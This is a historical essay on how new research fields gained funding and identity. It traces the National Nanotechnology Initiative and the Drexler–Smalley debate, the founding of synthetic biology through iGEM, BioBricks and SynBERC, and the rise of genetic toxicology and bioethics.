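|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 97 | 70 | 58 | 32 | 13 | 270 |
| 2001 | 150 | 125 | 88 | 40 | 61 | 464 |
| 2002 | 204 | 224 | 89 | 59 | 121 | 697 |
| 2004 | 256 | 291 | 202 | 106 | 134 | 989 |
| 2006 | 360 | 424 | 231 | 192 | 144 | 1,351 |

Spending on nanotechnology rose fivefold in six years, and no agency ever supplied much more than a third of it. AI research in the 1980s had relied far more heavily on military funding. Each agency controlled its own share, so a laboratory that lost one agency's support could apply to another. The Initiative planned to fund ten research centres for five years, at about $3 million a year each, along with shared equipment and training.

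Some of this growth was relabelling. Agencies already spent $270 million in 2000, equal to 58% of the Initiative's first budget. The 2002 estimates showed a further rise of about $140 million, and officials told the National Research Council that 25 to 30% of it ($35 million to $42 million) came from reclassifying or reallocating existing research money. For 2003 the administration asked for another $105 million, but officials said that only the increases for the NSF and the National Institutes of Health, which totalled $24 million, included new funding. More than three-quarters of the requested rise was therefore not new money.

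The officials' estimate combines reclassified research, which is the same work under a new heading, with reallocated money, which is new to nanotechnology but taken from another subject. Nobody seems to have separated the two or made a similar estimate for later years. Relabelling may also have continued after the estimates. The National Institute of Standards and Technology expected to spend $38 million in 2002 but later reported $77 million, and research programmes rarely double within a year.

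The official definition made it easy for scientists to join the field without changing their subject. It covered work on structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres whose small size gives them new properties, which includes a great deal of chemistry, electronics and molecular biology. By Snodin and Kinniment's definition of a self-sustaining field, nanotechnology now had diverse funding and plenty of groups seeking it, but its identity was weak, since a microscopist and a drug chemist might have little in common except the scale at which they worked.

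The definition did not exclude Drexler's goal of atomically precise manufacturing. One of the Initiative's "grand challenges" was to make materials that are correct at the level of single atoms and molecules, and its plans mentioned nanorobotics. But the Foresight Institute complained that none of the money went directly to this goal, and that none of about two dozen talks at the Initiative's 2003 conference discussed it.

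### The exchange of 2003

Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for fullerenes, had spent a decade campaigning for a national programme. He argued in Scientific American in September 2001 that assemblers were impossible for two reasons. A machine controlling a reaction would have to hold many atoms at once in a tiny space, and its "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky to release the atoms they held.

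Drexler replied in an open letter, which Chemical & Engineering News, the American Chemical Society's magazine, printed that December with three further letters. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that enzymes and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells do precise chemistry without them, and that an assembler would likewise position whole reactive molecules.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he argued that the enzymes we know work in water and so cannot make silicon, steel or most of the other materials of modern technology. If Drexler meant an enzyme-like chemistry that worked without water, Smalley said, it had "eluded us for centuries". He also asked how the machine would find the right enzyme, detect damage and correct errors.

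Drexler's second letter dropped the comparison with biology. He described factories that had computers and conveyors but no enzymes or roaming robots. He argued that the atoms in a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing needs to grip each one separately. Holding molecules in position would bring the right parts together repeatedly and keep the wrong ones apart, which would prevent most side reactions. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions or choose another target.

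Smalley thought this last step revealed the problem. Pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but usually not the intended one, because many atoms have to move in the right way at once. He thought the reactions that would work reliably under mechanical control made up "a very, very short list". A machine that could do more would need a tool much like an enzyme, which would have to work in a liquid.

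The real disagreement was therefore about the length of that list. Only experiments could have settled it, and neither man had any to report. Drexler relied on theory and Smalley on his judgement as a chemist. Each put the burden of proof on the other. Drexler took Smalley's attack on fingers as a sign that nobody had found a valid criticism, and Smalley took Drexler's lack of a working strategy as an admission of defeat. According to The New Atlantis (2004), no critic had sustained a scientific case against Drexler, but that would not show that his design worked.

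Much of the exchange concerned who was entitled to speak on the subject. Smalley contrasted "real chemistry" with Drexler's "pretend world" and appealed to the chemical community for support. He had read essays by Houston schoolchildren, many of whom worried about self-replicating robots. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Drexler wrote as a strategist, warning that failing to develop the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament, and asked for an independent scientific review.

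Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, call this boundary work, an effort to decide what counts as nanotechnology and who may represent it. They argue that the magazine contributed to it by turning a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposed camps. The point-and-counterpoint format supports this argument, though Smalley's article and Drexler's open letter show that the quarrel existed before the magazine printed it.

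Funding made it more important who counted as part of the field. McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, shows that the Initiative's advocates promoted it with optimistic accounts of how nanotechnology would improve societies and economies. Drexler had helped make such promises familiar, but he had also warned of the dangers, and Smalley feared that these warnings would reduce public support.

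In June of the following year, Drexler published a paper that backed away from the gray goo scenario, according to the Foresight Institute's *new beginnings in nanotechnology policy*. By then the Initiative had been funding other people for more than three years.

### Hostility or lack of results

Muehlhauser studied this history for the philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted lessons for research on risks from advanced AI. He suggests that Drexler's community damaged its own prospects by seeking popular attention before it had done much scientific work, and by being dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields who could have supplied recruits and grants. Chemists resented the attention, wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money, and kept the newcomers out.

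Muehlhauser's parallel case is cryonics, the preservation of people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Cryonicists also sought press attention early and annoyed cryobiologists, who study how cold affects living tissue. According to the cryonicist Mike Darwin, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, changed their societies' bylaws to block new cryonicist members, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser notes that Darwin is not a neutral source. Only about 250 people had been preserved by the time Muehlhauser wrote.

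Publicity alone is a weak explanation for the exclusion of Drexler's community. The Initiative's supporters also made sweeping promises, and they received more than a billion dollars a year. Smalley even told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology. His quarrel with Drexler came too late to explain the original exclusion. Muehlhauser dates the Initiative to 2003, under George W. Bush, but the agencies drafted their plan in 1999. Older resentment among chemists could still have influenced that plan.

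The rival explanation is that the community had no working technology to demonstrate. Muehlhauser says that doubtful feasibility might entirely account for the slow growth of both cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. His two cases cannot settle which explanation is right, because both fields faced hostility from neighbouring fields, and nobody has revived a frozen patient or built an assembler.

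DNA nanotechnology, which builds tiny structures out of strands of DNA, is a more useful comparison. Snodin and Kinniment describe Ned Seeman working on it almost alone for 20 years, producing structures that were impressive but had no practical use. In the early 2000s, better tools made more exciting structures possible and other groups joined. Snodin and Kinniment date the field's establishment to 2001, partly because of the new Initiative, and judge that atomically precise manufacturing never became established. Seeman was an experimenter working within existing science, so he also had less reason to quarrel with researchers in neighbouring fields. But early results helped quantum computing too, since Shor's algorithm and a small working circuit attracted money before anybody had a useful machine.

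Lack of results therefore looks like the main cause, with hostility making it worse. The two are hard to separate completely, since people without grants cannot easily build prototypes, and Drexler said American progress had been held back by the belief that his goal was impossible. Yet Binnig and Rohrer had started without their managers' approval, and Hansma's group had worked with tin foil and pawn-shop diamonds. A newcomer to their field could image graphite and publish the picture. Drexler told Smalley that atomically precise manufacturing could not come from "a collection of uncoordinated science projects", which left a professor with a spare bench and one student very little to start on.

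## Synthetic biology and its organised beginnings

In the summer of 2004, a few months after Drexler and Smalley argued in print, five teams of students entered a competition at MIT to design bacteria with new functions. Their field was synthetic biology, which applies engineering methods to living cells. Unlike atomically precise manufacturing, it had projects small enough for a beginner to attempt. Its founders also set out to create a community, and within about six years of the first well-known results they had organised a conference series, the student competition, a catalogue of standard parts and a federally funded research centre.

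### Two genetic circuits

Some genes make proteins called repressors, which switch off other genes. Researchers can connect several such genes into a genetic circuit, which makes a cell behave in a planned way. In January 2000, *Nature* published papers describing two of the first such circuits in the same issue.

Tim Gardner, Charles Cantor and Jim Collins of Boston University built a toggle switch in the bacterium *E. coli*. Each of its two genes made a repressor that switched off the other gene, so only one could be active at a time. A chemical disabled one repressor and heat disabled the other, so the researchers could flip the switch either way. The bacteria stayed in the chosen state for several generations after the signal ended, which made the circuit a simple memory.

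Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler of Princeton built the repressilator, a ring of three repressor genes in which each gene switches off the next. Elowitz told Asimov Press' *Synthetic Origins* that he had the idea as a graduate student in 1996 or 1997. No fixed pattern of on and off can last in the ring, because if the first gene is on, the second is off and the third is on, which switches off the first. Proteins take time to build up and break down, so the genes switch on and off in turn, and the cells glowed and dimmed in cycles. These cycles varied widely between cells. Both groups designed their circuits with mathematical models but had to keep replacing parts until the cells behaved as the models predicted.

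Some of the money came from military agencies interested in computers. Tom Knight, an MIT engineer, expected transistors to stop working once they became so small that individual atoms mattered. Biochemistry can put atoms exactly where a designer wants them, and Knight told IEEE Pulse that biology is "the nanotechnology that works". In 1996 he proposed a summer study of "cellular computing" to DARPA, and with its support he set up a microbiology laboratory inside MIT's computer science department. Knight admits that he produced nothing of great importance in the next three or four years.

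DARPA started a larger programme on combining biology with electronics in 1997. According to Kinniment, in *Genetic Circuits*, one reason was that Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, had used DNA to solve a computing problem three years earlier. The programme led to a similar one at the Office of Naval Research, which paid for the toggle switch. Kinniment credits government money with both of the *Nature* papers but gives evidence only for the toggle switch. Much of the account comes from Gardner and Hawkins (2013), in *Synthetic Biology*, and Gardner was himself funded by the programme. Genome sequencing databases that listed thousands of possible parts and ready-made laboratory kits also mattered, as did cuts in funding for the physical sciences, which led some physicists to look at biology.

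Snodin and Kinniment date the establishment of genetic circuits to 2000, which makes it the quickest of their fields to become self-sustaining. The two papers attracted more money and interest, but in 2000 the subject had no conference of its own and much of its known funding came from defence agencies. It therefore seems unlikely that the field already had diverse funding and a clear identity. *The PLOS ONE Synthetic Biology Collection* dates the start of the scientific community to 2004.

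### A conference, a competition and a catalogue

The first international conference, Synthetic Biology 1.0 (SB1.0), took place at MIT in the summer of 2004. Biologists, chemists and physicists attended, along with engineers and computer scientists who wanted to know whether methods such as using standard parts would work in cells. The series later moved abroad. Calvert (2010), a social scientist who studied the field from inside, describes the 2008 meeting in Hong Kong as its largest conference up to then.

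The International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM) student competition began as a short MIT course in January 2003. MIT Technology Review's *Rewiring Cells* (2011) names its creators as Knight, Gerald Sussman, Drew Endy and Randy Rettberg, who had left a senior job at a computer company to learn biology in Knight's laboratory. Students in the course designed cells that would blink, but could not finish them because making the DNA took too long. The competition had 5 teams in 2004, 13 in 2005, 130 in 2010 and 353, from more than 40 countries, in 2019.

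iGEM recruited people long before they had to choose a supervisor or a discipline. Students from several subjects chose a project together and presented it to hundreds of others at the end. Each team also needed advisers and a laboratory, so the competition involved established staff in the field as well. This is the kind of sustained contact with possible recruits that Frickel and Gross think helps a movement succeed, and training fellowships in AI safety research have a similar purpose. The number of teams measures how many people tried synthetic biology, however, and many participants must have gone on to do something else.

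The teams built with DNA parts that followed a standard called the BioBrick, which Knight proposed in 2003. He had found that every experiment he wanted to do required a second one to make the necessary DNA, and that biologists had some 30 ways of making it. Each BioBrick part has the same standard sequences at its two ends, so any two parts can be joined, and the combined piece can be joined to others in the same way. Knight and Rettberg modelled their catalogue, the Registry of Standard Biological Parts, on a 1,000-page book of electronic components. By 2011 it had more than 7,000 entries, thousands of them from iGEM students.

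The parts were less reliable than electronic ones. A resistor works much the same in any radio, but a gene's effect depends on the cell and on the other genes in the circuit, so parts that worked in one design often failed in another. Other researchers developed ways to join many pieces of DNA at once, and by 2014 few people outside iGEM assembled BioBricks. Gardner and Hawkins had concluded in 2013 that nobody had yet validated the field's founding premise, that standard components would revolutionise bioengineering.

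Rettberg answered that undergraduates could build working systems in a few months. None of their projects was commercially viable by 2011, although a company planned to test an arsenic detector designed by an Edinburgh team. The registry probably did more for the community than for engineering. It let students contribute something others could use and gave people from different disciplines a shared vocabulary.

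Journals came later. Synthetic biology papers often added little to biological knowledge, explaining instead how to build something that worked, and were hard to place in established journals. Many authors turned to *PLOS ONE*, a general journal that accepts sound research regardless of its likely importance and published two synthetic biology papers in its first issue in 2006. Two of the field's leading researchers went on to edit specialist journals: Ron Weiss, Knight's former student, at *Systems and Synthetic Biology*, and Christopher Voigt at *ACS Synthetic Biology*. Another specialist journal, *Synthetic Biology*, opened in 2016 with an editorial in which its editor-in-chief, Jean Peccoud, promised to serve "all members of a diverse community", including people who worked in community laboratories outside universities (Peccoud, 2016).

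### SynBERC

The field received a large civilian grant in 2006, when the NSF funded the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC). Its members came from UC Berkeley, UC San Francisco (UCSF), MIT, Harvard and Prairie View A&M University in Texas. MIT News reported the grant as $17 million over five years, while UCSF's *Synthetic Biology* (2006) gave $16 million. Either figure is a little over $3 million a year, about what the National Nanotechnology Initiative planned to spend on each of its ten research centres. The NSF renewed its support for another five years.

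Jay Keasling of Berkeley, who had engineered microbes to make an ingredient of the malaria drug artemisinin, directed the centre. Its researchers worked on basic tools and parts, and nearly 50 companies, non-profits and industry associations joined as partners.

SynBERC also employed people to study the ethics and security of the research. The same techniques that produce a drug might help somebody make a dangerous organism, and many scientists remembered the public opposition to genetically modified crops. Paul Rabinow, an anthropologist at Berkeley, led the early work under the name Human Practices. He wanted social scientists to work alongside the biologists and influence the research while it was under way, instead of judging its effects afterwards. The arrangement broke down, and the centre replaced him. In a later book about the experience, Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett complained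 that the biologists had shown little interest in working this way. The book gives only one side of the quarrel, but Rabinow and Bennett did have much less power than the biologists, who ran the centre.

EBRC's *Synberc (Synthetic Biology Research Center)* lists four areas for the centre's later group, Policy & Practices: biosafety and biosecurity, environmental applications and regulation, ownership and sharing, and the development of the community and its leaders. These areas mostly concern how to carry out and apply the research responsibly. They leave less room for asking whether the field should pursue some of its aims at all, a question that more independent social scientists might have raised.

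As the end of the grant approached, people in the field worried that nobody would be left to lead it. SynBERC called for a national initiative in engineering biology, and its members founded the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) when the grant ended in 2016. In the history on its website, EBRC describes SynBERC's limited procedures for admitting new members as a critical weakness. SynBERC created an affiliate programme for junior faculty only late in the grant period.

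EBRC took over coordination. In 2019 it published a research roadmap with goals for the next 20 years, and *An Assessment of Engineering Biology* (EBRC, 2023) compared progress with the first of those goals. In October 2024 the NSF awarded money to a new international centre for biofoundries, which are automated laboratories for building and testing engineered organisms, with EBRC as a key partner. The organisation therefore lasted longer than the grant that created its community, although the NSF was still paying for some of the work around it.

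### Who made up the field

Raimbault, Cointet and Joly (2016), in *Mapping the Emergence of Synthetic Biology*, tested how important the founders were. They searched a large database for "synthetic biology" and 11 related terms, and by July 2015 had found 4,605 papers by more than 11,000 authors. The number of papers had grown by about 34% a year since 2000, which means it doubled roughly every two and a half years. By looking at which earlier works the papers cited together, they identified four approaches:

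- *BioBrick engineering* treats genes as components of circuits. It was the most central approach and included most of the papers that set out a vision for the field.
- *Genome engineering* makes or simplifies an organism's whole set of genes. The genome scientist Craig Venter's institute dominated it.
- *Metabolic engineering* changes a cell's chemistry so that it makes useful substances. It was an older field, and some of its researchers had adopted the new name.
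- *Protocell creation* tries to build simple cells from scratch, partly to understand the origin of life. It was mostly European and had been declining.

The field was becoming more cohesive. The share of authors publishing in it for the first time fell from 89% in 2004 to 70% in 2014. Raimbault and his colleagues also drew a co-authorship network, which links researchers who have written a paper together. By 2015 the largest connected group contained 51% of authors, up from a much smaller share in 2008 but still well below the roughly 80% that is normal in the life sciences. Many small groups were not connected to the rest of the network.

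The leadership was much more concentrated. Raimbault and his colleagues scored each author by multiplying the citation impact of their papers by their centrality, a measure of how often they connect other researchers in the network. The 30 authors with the highest scores had co-written 77 of the 100 works that the field cited most. Twenty-five of them worked in the United States, although American authors contributed to fewer than half of the papers. Nine belonged to SynBERC, including Keasling, Endy, Voigt, Weiss and Collins.

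The study cannot show how much the SynBERC grant contributed to its members' central position, because the NSF chose researchers who were already prominent. The results also probably exaggerate the importance of the BioBrick approach, because several of the search terms concern circuits and standard parts and none is specific to metabolic engineering.

The people who built the field's institutions did not always write its most influential papers. Knight and Rettberg are not in the top 30. Elowitz and Venter are, but by the study's count neither had a role in iGEM, SynBERC or the main conferences. Endy both built institutions and wrote influential papers. He also coordinated six reports on governing synthetic biology, more than anyone else in the group.

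Most of the leaders also had business interests. Of the 29 with available biographical details, 27 had applied for patents and 17 had founded a company. These commercial ties may have made the field more credible to investors and governments, and they provided jobs outside universities. Many of the people advising on regulation could therefore also profit from the result.

### The British route

American researchers had begun organising themselves before the NSF created a centre. In Britain the research councils, which distribute public money for science, took more of the initiative. The council for biology held a workshop on synthetic biology in February 2007, and in 2008 it and the engineering council funded networks linking researchers across universities. They also used "sandpits", intensive meetings at which people who may not know one another develop joint research proposals.

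Social scientists took part from the start. Calvert was a founder member of one network, sat on a national working party and helped develop proposals at a sandpit. The councils also held a public dialogue. UKRI's *Synthetic biology dialogue* (2010) records that their two chief executives then wrote to the government's chief scientific adviser about the public's concerns over regulation. This gave outsiders a way to be heard, but the councils were also promoting the research.

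Research centres came later, including one at the University of Manchester, where social scientists helped measure the field. *Tracking the emergence of synthetic biology* (Shapira, Kwon and Youtie, 2017) introduces a method for finding synthetic biology papers using keywords from a benchmark set.

The British approach produced a lot of research. Britain contributed to 11.6% of the papers that Raimbault and his colleagues found, and four of its universities were among the 20 most productive institutions. But none of the 30 leading authors worked in Britain. American researchers had started earlier, which may explain this better than any difference in how the two countries organised funding.

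### A community or a funding label

Paying people to attend a council's network meetings does not make them think of themselves as synthetic biologists. *Discipline building in synthetic biology* (Bensaude Vincent, 2013) describes stages of growth much like Mullins's, but focuses on how a field's members develop a shared identity through the way they talk about its past and future.

Two of the sociologists she cites, Molyneux-Hodgson and Meyer, belonged to one of the British networks while they studied it. They found that policy-makers as well as scientists used the idea of a community to build support for synthetic biology before it was clear that one existed. Researchers who moved into the area often remained attached to their old disciplines. They had a practical reason to do so, since funders can stop favouring a term within a few years, and a biochemist who has kept her ties to biochemistry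 can still apply for other grants.

The publication figures are consistent with this. Newcomers made up most of the authors in 2014, and many of them probably regarded synthetic biology as a sideline. Metabolic engineers, for example, already had their own journal and conferences. Raimbault and his colleagues call synthetic biology an "umbrella term" that helped very different groups obtain resources, much as "nanotechnology" did. The European Commission's advisers counted 35 published definitions of synthetic biology.

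But the name meant more to the people at the centre, who ran the field's conferences, judged its iGEM competition and edited its journals. iGEM also gave thousands of students a common experience early in their careers. Synthetic biology therefore had a committed core and a much larger group of occasional contributors. Molyneux-Hodgson and Meyer were writing in 2009, when the British networks were about a year old, so their observations provide little evidence about researchers who trained in the field later.

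Even the field's core members were not strongly attached to the name "synthetic biology". Knight told IEEE Pulse that there was a "groundswell" to call the field engineering biology instead, and SynBERC's members chose that term for the consortium that replaced the center.

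## Genetic toxicology and bioethics, fields formed around harms

SynBERC's biologists brought in social scientists to study the risks of synthetic biology, but kept the power to replace them. Researchers in two older fields gained more authority over other people's technology. Genetic toxicologists test whether chemicals damage genes, and bioethicists study the moral problems of medicine and medical research. Both fields took shape in the United States around 1970, and their researchers found steady work once laws, courts or accrediting bodies began to call for it.

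### From laboratory tool to hazard

In 1941 Charlotte Auerbach and John Michael Robson, studying mustard gas at Edinburgh, discovered that chemicals can cause mutations, or lasting changes in genes. For the next 25 years geneticists used such chemicals, called mutagens, mainly to study how genes behave. *Chemical Consequences* (Frickel 2004) explains how some geneticists came to see mutagens as a public danger. They feared that pesticides, food preservatives, drugs and industrial products might be damaging the sperm and eggs of millions of people, and that the harm might stay hidden for generations. In 1968 the geneticist James Crow warned of a "genetic emergency".

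There was little evidence of an emergency. Tests on bacteria, yeast and fruit flies had shown that several classes of widely used chemicals were mutagenic, but nobody knew whether the human mutation rate was rising. Geneticists could not ethically expose people to suspect chemicals, and a substance that altered a bacterium might do nothing to a human egg. Some compared the danger to the drug thalidomide, which had caused severe birth defects, but thalidomide turned out to disrupt fetal growth without causing mutations. The field's founders were therefore asking for money partly to find out how serious the problem was.

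Frickel thinks the warnings appealed to geneticists because they gave an old worry a more respectable form. In the 1960s, Crow and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg had argued for a reformed eugenics that would improve human heredity through means such as genetic counselling. The public showed little interest in that but did want protection from pollution. Crow's and Lederberg's writings support Frickel's explanation in their own cases, but they are much weaker evidence about the hundreds of scientists who later joined.

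### Hollaender's society

Alexander Hollaender was unusually well placed to organise these geneticists. He directed the Biology Division of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US Atomic Energy Commission laboratory in Tennessee, from 1946 to 1966, then became a senior adviser there, responsible for symposia and international activities. He knew senior officials in Washington and had spent years arranging conferences and inviting foreign researchers to Tennessee.

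In January 1969 Hollaender and a few colleagues founded the Environmental Mutagen Society (EMS). They needed little more than a hasty survey of scientists' opinions, the help of Hollaender's lawyer, and 110 shares in the oil company Atlantic Richfield, which Hollaender got from friends at the Anderson Foundation.

Oak Ridge had its own reasons to welcome the subject. Federal support for basic research fell by 10% in real terms between 1968 and 1971, and the Atomic Energy Commission was encouraging its laboratories to look beyond nuclear work. In 1961 the Commission paid for essentially everything at Oak Ridge. By 1969, 14% of the laboratory's work was non-nuclear and funded by other sponsors, compared with less than 1% at the other national laboratories. Geneticists who had studied radiation damage could study chemical damage with much the same organisms and skills.

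The society had 87 members in June 1969 and 452 a year later. It charged only $10 a year and soon admitted anyone with relevant knowledge, whether or not they were geneticists. By December 1969 it had 276 members from 31 departments or disciplines, and 44 of them worked in industrial laboratories.

The leadership was less varied. Of the 24 officers and councillors in August 1970, 13 worked for the government, including five at Oak Ridge, and most were established, middle-aged researchers. This fits Frickel and Gross's proposition that senior people are best able to take risks on a new movement. But Frickel published this history a year before he and Gross published their general theory, so the case may have helped shape the proposition and is not an independent test of it.

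The founders kept the field open to several disciplines for practical reasons. Geneticists knew how to detect mutations, but they needed chemists to trace a substance through air, water and soil, and toxicologists to introduce the tests into routine safety work. No university department taught all of these skills. A broad membership also gave the society more agencies and companies to ask for money. Hollaender expected companies to resist regulation less if they had taken part from the beginning.

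The council limited this openness by repeatedly putting off proposals to cover birth defects and cancer, because some members feared these topics would "dilute the genetic thrust" of the society. Geneticists could claim unrivalled expertise only on inherited mutations. Frickel calls the result an interdiscipline, a field whose members intend to keep it open to neighbouring fields rather than turn it into a discipline.

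### The information centre and the journals

The society's first large project was the Environmental Mutagen Information Center at Oak Ridge. Its staff collected papers on chemical mutagens, condensed the results into standard tables and indexed them on a computer. Anyone could request a free search, and in 1972 the centre received 222 requests, including a few from city governments and high school students.

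In the autumn of 1970 Heinrich Malling, the centre's director, wrote that there was essentially no money for testing pollutants. Agencies, companies and foundations contributed small sums, usually for a year at a time. In 1972 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the new National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) made larger commitments, and by 1977 NIEHS alone was giving the centre $190,000 a year. NIEHS also hired Frederick de Serres from Oak Ridge to run a mutagenesis branch, which gave the field a second institutional base.

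The existing journal *Mutation Research* added three sections between 1973 and 1976, for new testing methods, reviews of particular chemicals, and test results. The test results section accepted negative results, which regulators need as much as positive ones. Between 1968 and 1972, entries on chemical mutagens in the journal's index rose nearly sevenfold per volume, while entries on radiation rose by about a quarter. General growth in mutation research therefore cannot explain the increase in chemical entries. The society did not start its own journal until 1983.

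### Activists who presented themselves as neutral

Frickel's central claim is that the founders were activists who pursued government control of mutagens through ordinary scientific tasks, by sitting on committees, teaching methods and designing tests. In 1972, for example, one of the society's committees considered how to extend the Delaney Clause, a ban on food additives that cause cancer, to substances that cause mutations or birth defects. Another committee argued in *Science* in 1975 that authorities had to identify mutagens before these could damage the population. Samuel Epstein, the society's secretary, helped draft the first version of a federal law on toxic chemicals, and he and two other members testified at Senate hearings in 1971.

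The society nevertheless presented itself as a neutral source of facts. When the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked for information, Hollaender wanted to make clear that the society would act only as a resource and would not help develop "any action program". A committee also advised against endorsing particular laboratories or tests. The society's tax-exempt status already restricted its lobbying, and neutrality made it easier to accept money from both sides of a future argument over regulation. Drug and chemical companies gave about $6,000 for the 1971 conference.

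The Japanese mutagen society found it harder to stay out of politics. One of its representatives told the Americans in 1972 that left-wing parties were using environmental problems to attack the government, and that this had seriously hindered the society's development. This is a single report, but it suggests what the American society was trying to avoid.

Frickel admits that many of these scientists would not recognise themselves as activists. The word is also very broad if it includes running workshops and compiling bibliographies, which the founders of most fields do. Frickel replies that these scientists had a different purpose, and that geneticists who cared only about their own profession would have guarded their methods instead of teaching them to outsiders. But teaching the methods also increased demand for them, and Oak Ridge's researchers needed new sponsors. Allen (2005), reviewing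 the book, lists new money, new laboratories and government interest alongside environmental activism. Scientists would have behaved in much the same way whether they were worried about mutations or budgets, so it is hard to tell their motives apart from the historical record.

### A cheap test

Tests on mammals were too slow and expensive for the thousands of chemicals in use. Bruce Ames, a biochemist at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a test on *Salmonella* bacteria that have a faulty gene and so cannot make histidine, which they need to grow. A researcher spreads millions of them on a plate that contains almost no histidine and adds the chemical. If the chemical causes mutations, some will by chance repair the fault, and each repaired bacterium will multiply into a visible colony. If many more colonies grow than on an untreated plate, the chemical is probably a mutagen.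 Some substances become harmful only after the body has altered them, so the researcher can add liver extract to imitate that step.

Ames's *Salmonella* test took two to three days and cost very little, according to a 1975 comparison that Frickel reprints. The test for mutations at specific genes in mammals took two to three months, at a "high to very high" cost. Ames's test had many competitors, since researchers developed roughly 200 testing systems between 1971 and 1986, but it required little equipment, and people trained in different disciplines could compare their results. Companies could also use it to identify and drop a harmful compound before spending much on its development.

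In 1973 Ames and his colleagues announced that "carcinogens are mutagens", which made the Ames test a quick way to screen for substances that might cause cancer. Frickel thinks people at first overestimated how well it predicted cancer. According to the podcast Distillations, Ames became a hero of the environmental movement and later called concerns about chemicals overblown.

### Regulation as a customer

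*Genes and Environment*, a retrospective on the Japanese society's journal, dates proposals for testing pesticides and drugs for mutagenicity to 1969 and 1970. Congress took up the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1971 and passed it in 1976. The Act included mutations in the testing requirements for new chemicals, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administered. The agency published standard procedures two years later, and a growing number of private laboratories sold the tests.

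Frickel attributes this legal market to the scientists' campaign. He is partly right, because the bill's supporters, including the EPA's first head, William Ruckelshaus, cited the lack of data on mutagens to argue for it. But the bill concerned toxic chemicals in general, and Congress was passing many environmental laws at the time, so it might well have passed without the geneticists. The geneticists probably had more influence on the bill's attention to mutations, and they had tests ready when regulators needed them.

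The prospect of regulation helped the field years before the Act passed. In 1969, companies sent scientists to the society partly because they expected rules and wanted early access to the decisions. By 1976 the field had several federal sponsors, industrial customers and many groups working on a shared problem, so it was probably self-sustaining by Snodin and Kinniment's definition.

It managed this without its own university departments, which still did not exist when Frickel wrote. Researchers first learned the methods in federal laboratories and at short courses, such as a three-day workshop at Brown University in 1971. Later, public health and environmental science programmes also taught them. The international association of mutagen societies had 13 member societies and about 4,000 members in 2017, according to *The general Assembly of the International Association of Environmental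 Mutagenesis and Genomics*.

The new customers did not pay for everything the founders wanted. In 1966 geneticists advising the National Institutes of Health asked for a registry of mutagens, a screening programme, better tests, and the monitoring of human populations for new mutations. Within ten years they had the registry and a legal basis for screening, and new tests followed quickly. Monitoring, which might have shown whether the original fear was justified, was difficult and expensive and made little progress.

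Cancer research offered more money and results that mattered to people already alive. By the 1980s, cancer had replaced inherited damage as the main reason for testing. The geneticist H. J. Muller had complained to Lederberg in 1950 that mutation research should not have to be "a tail to the cancer kite". The field had found lasting support, but mostly for work on cancer, which its founders had tried to keep out of the society.

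### Two centres for bioethics

The founders of genetic toxicology were mostly experts on the substances they warned about. Many of the first bioethicists were theologians or philosophers with no medical training. Muehlhauser studied their history more thoroughly than his other cases, though he relied on published accounts and warns that his summary might be substantially wrong.

For decades American doctors had been the accepted authorities on medical ethics, which they largely understood as treating patients competently and professionally. From the 1960s, heart transplants and kidney dialysis raised questions that doctors could not answer through competence alone, such as who should receive a treatment when there was not enough for everyone. Scandals also damaged trust. In the Tuskegee study, for example, government researchers had left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease.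 Most doctors did not want to spend time on ethical questions, and a few scholars began to work on them full-time.

Daniel Callahan and Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center in 1969. Its early supporters included John D. Rockefeller III, Elizabeth Dollard, the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. Callahan had expected a staff of four or five at most, and the centre's growth astonished him. It hired researchers, ran workshops, invited visiting scholars and published the *Hastings Center Report*, which soon became the field's leading journal.

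The Kennedy Foundation paid for a second centre, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University, in 1971. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. It built a research library and edited an encyclopedia and a bibliography, so newcomers could find a literature scattered across theology, law, philosophy and medicine. The foundation also supported teaching programmes at Harvard and the University of Wisconsin.

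Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without philanthropists. The sociologists Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, whom he quotes, go further, saying it would probably have been "stillborn" without private foundations and federal agencies.

### Commissions, courts and hospitals

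By the mid-1970s the two centres had people who could advise public bodies. Congress set up a national commission on research with human subjects in 1974. The commission's Belmont Report (1978) set out ethical principles for such research, and its main author was Tom Beauchamp of the Kennedy Institute. Beauchamp and James Childress also wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook built on four principles: respect for a patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice.

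The courts created a different kind of demand, for hospital ethics committees. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed the family and doctors of Karen Quinlan, a permanently unconscious young woman, to withdraw her ventilator if a hospital ethics committee agreed that she had no reasonable prospect of recovering awareness. A survey of more than 400 hospitals, each with over 200 beds, published in 1983, found that only 4.3% had such a committee.

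A presidential commission then published a model law for setting up ethics committees, and by 1985 about 60% of hospitals had a committee. The rise may be smaller than it looks if the two surveys covered different kinds of hospital. In 1988 the main body that accredits American hospitals began to require a committee or an equivalent. According to the bioethicist Albert Jonsen, the members had no well-defined task except to think about ethics. Bioethicists could offer them a vocabulary and a method.

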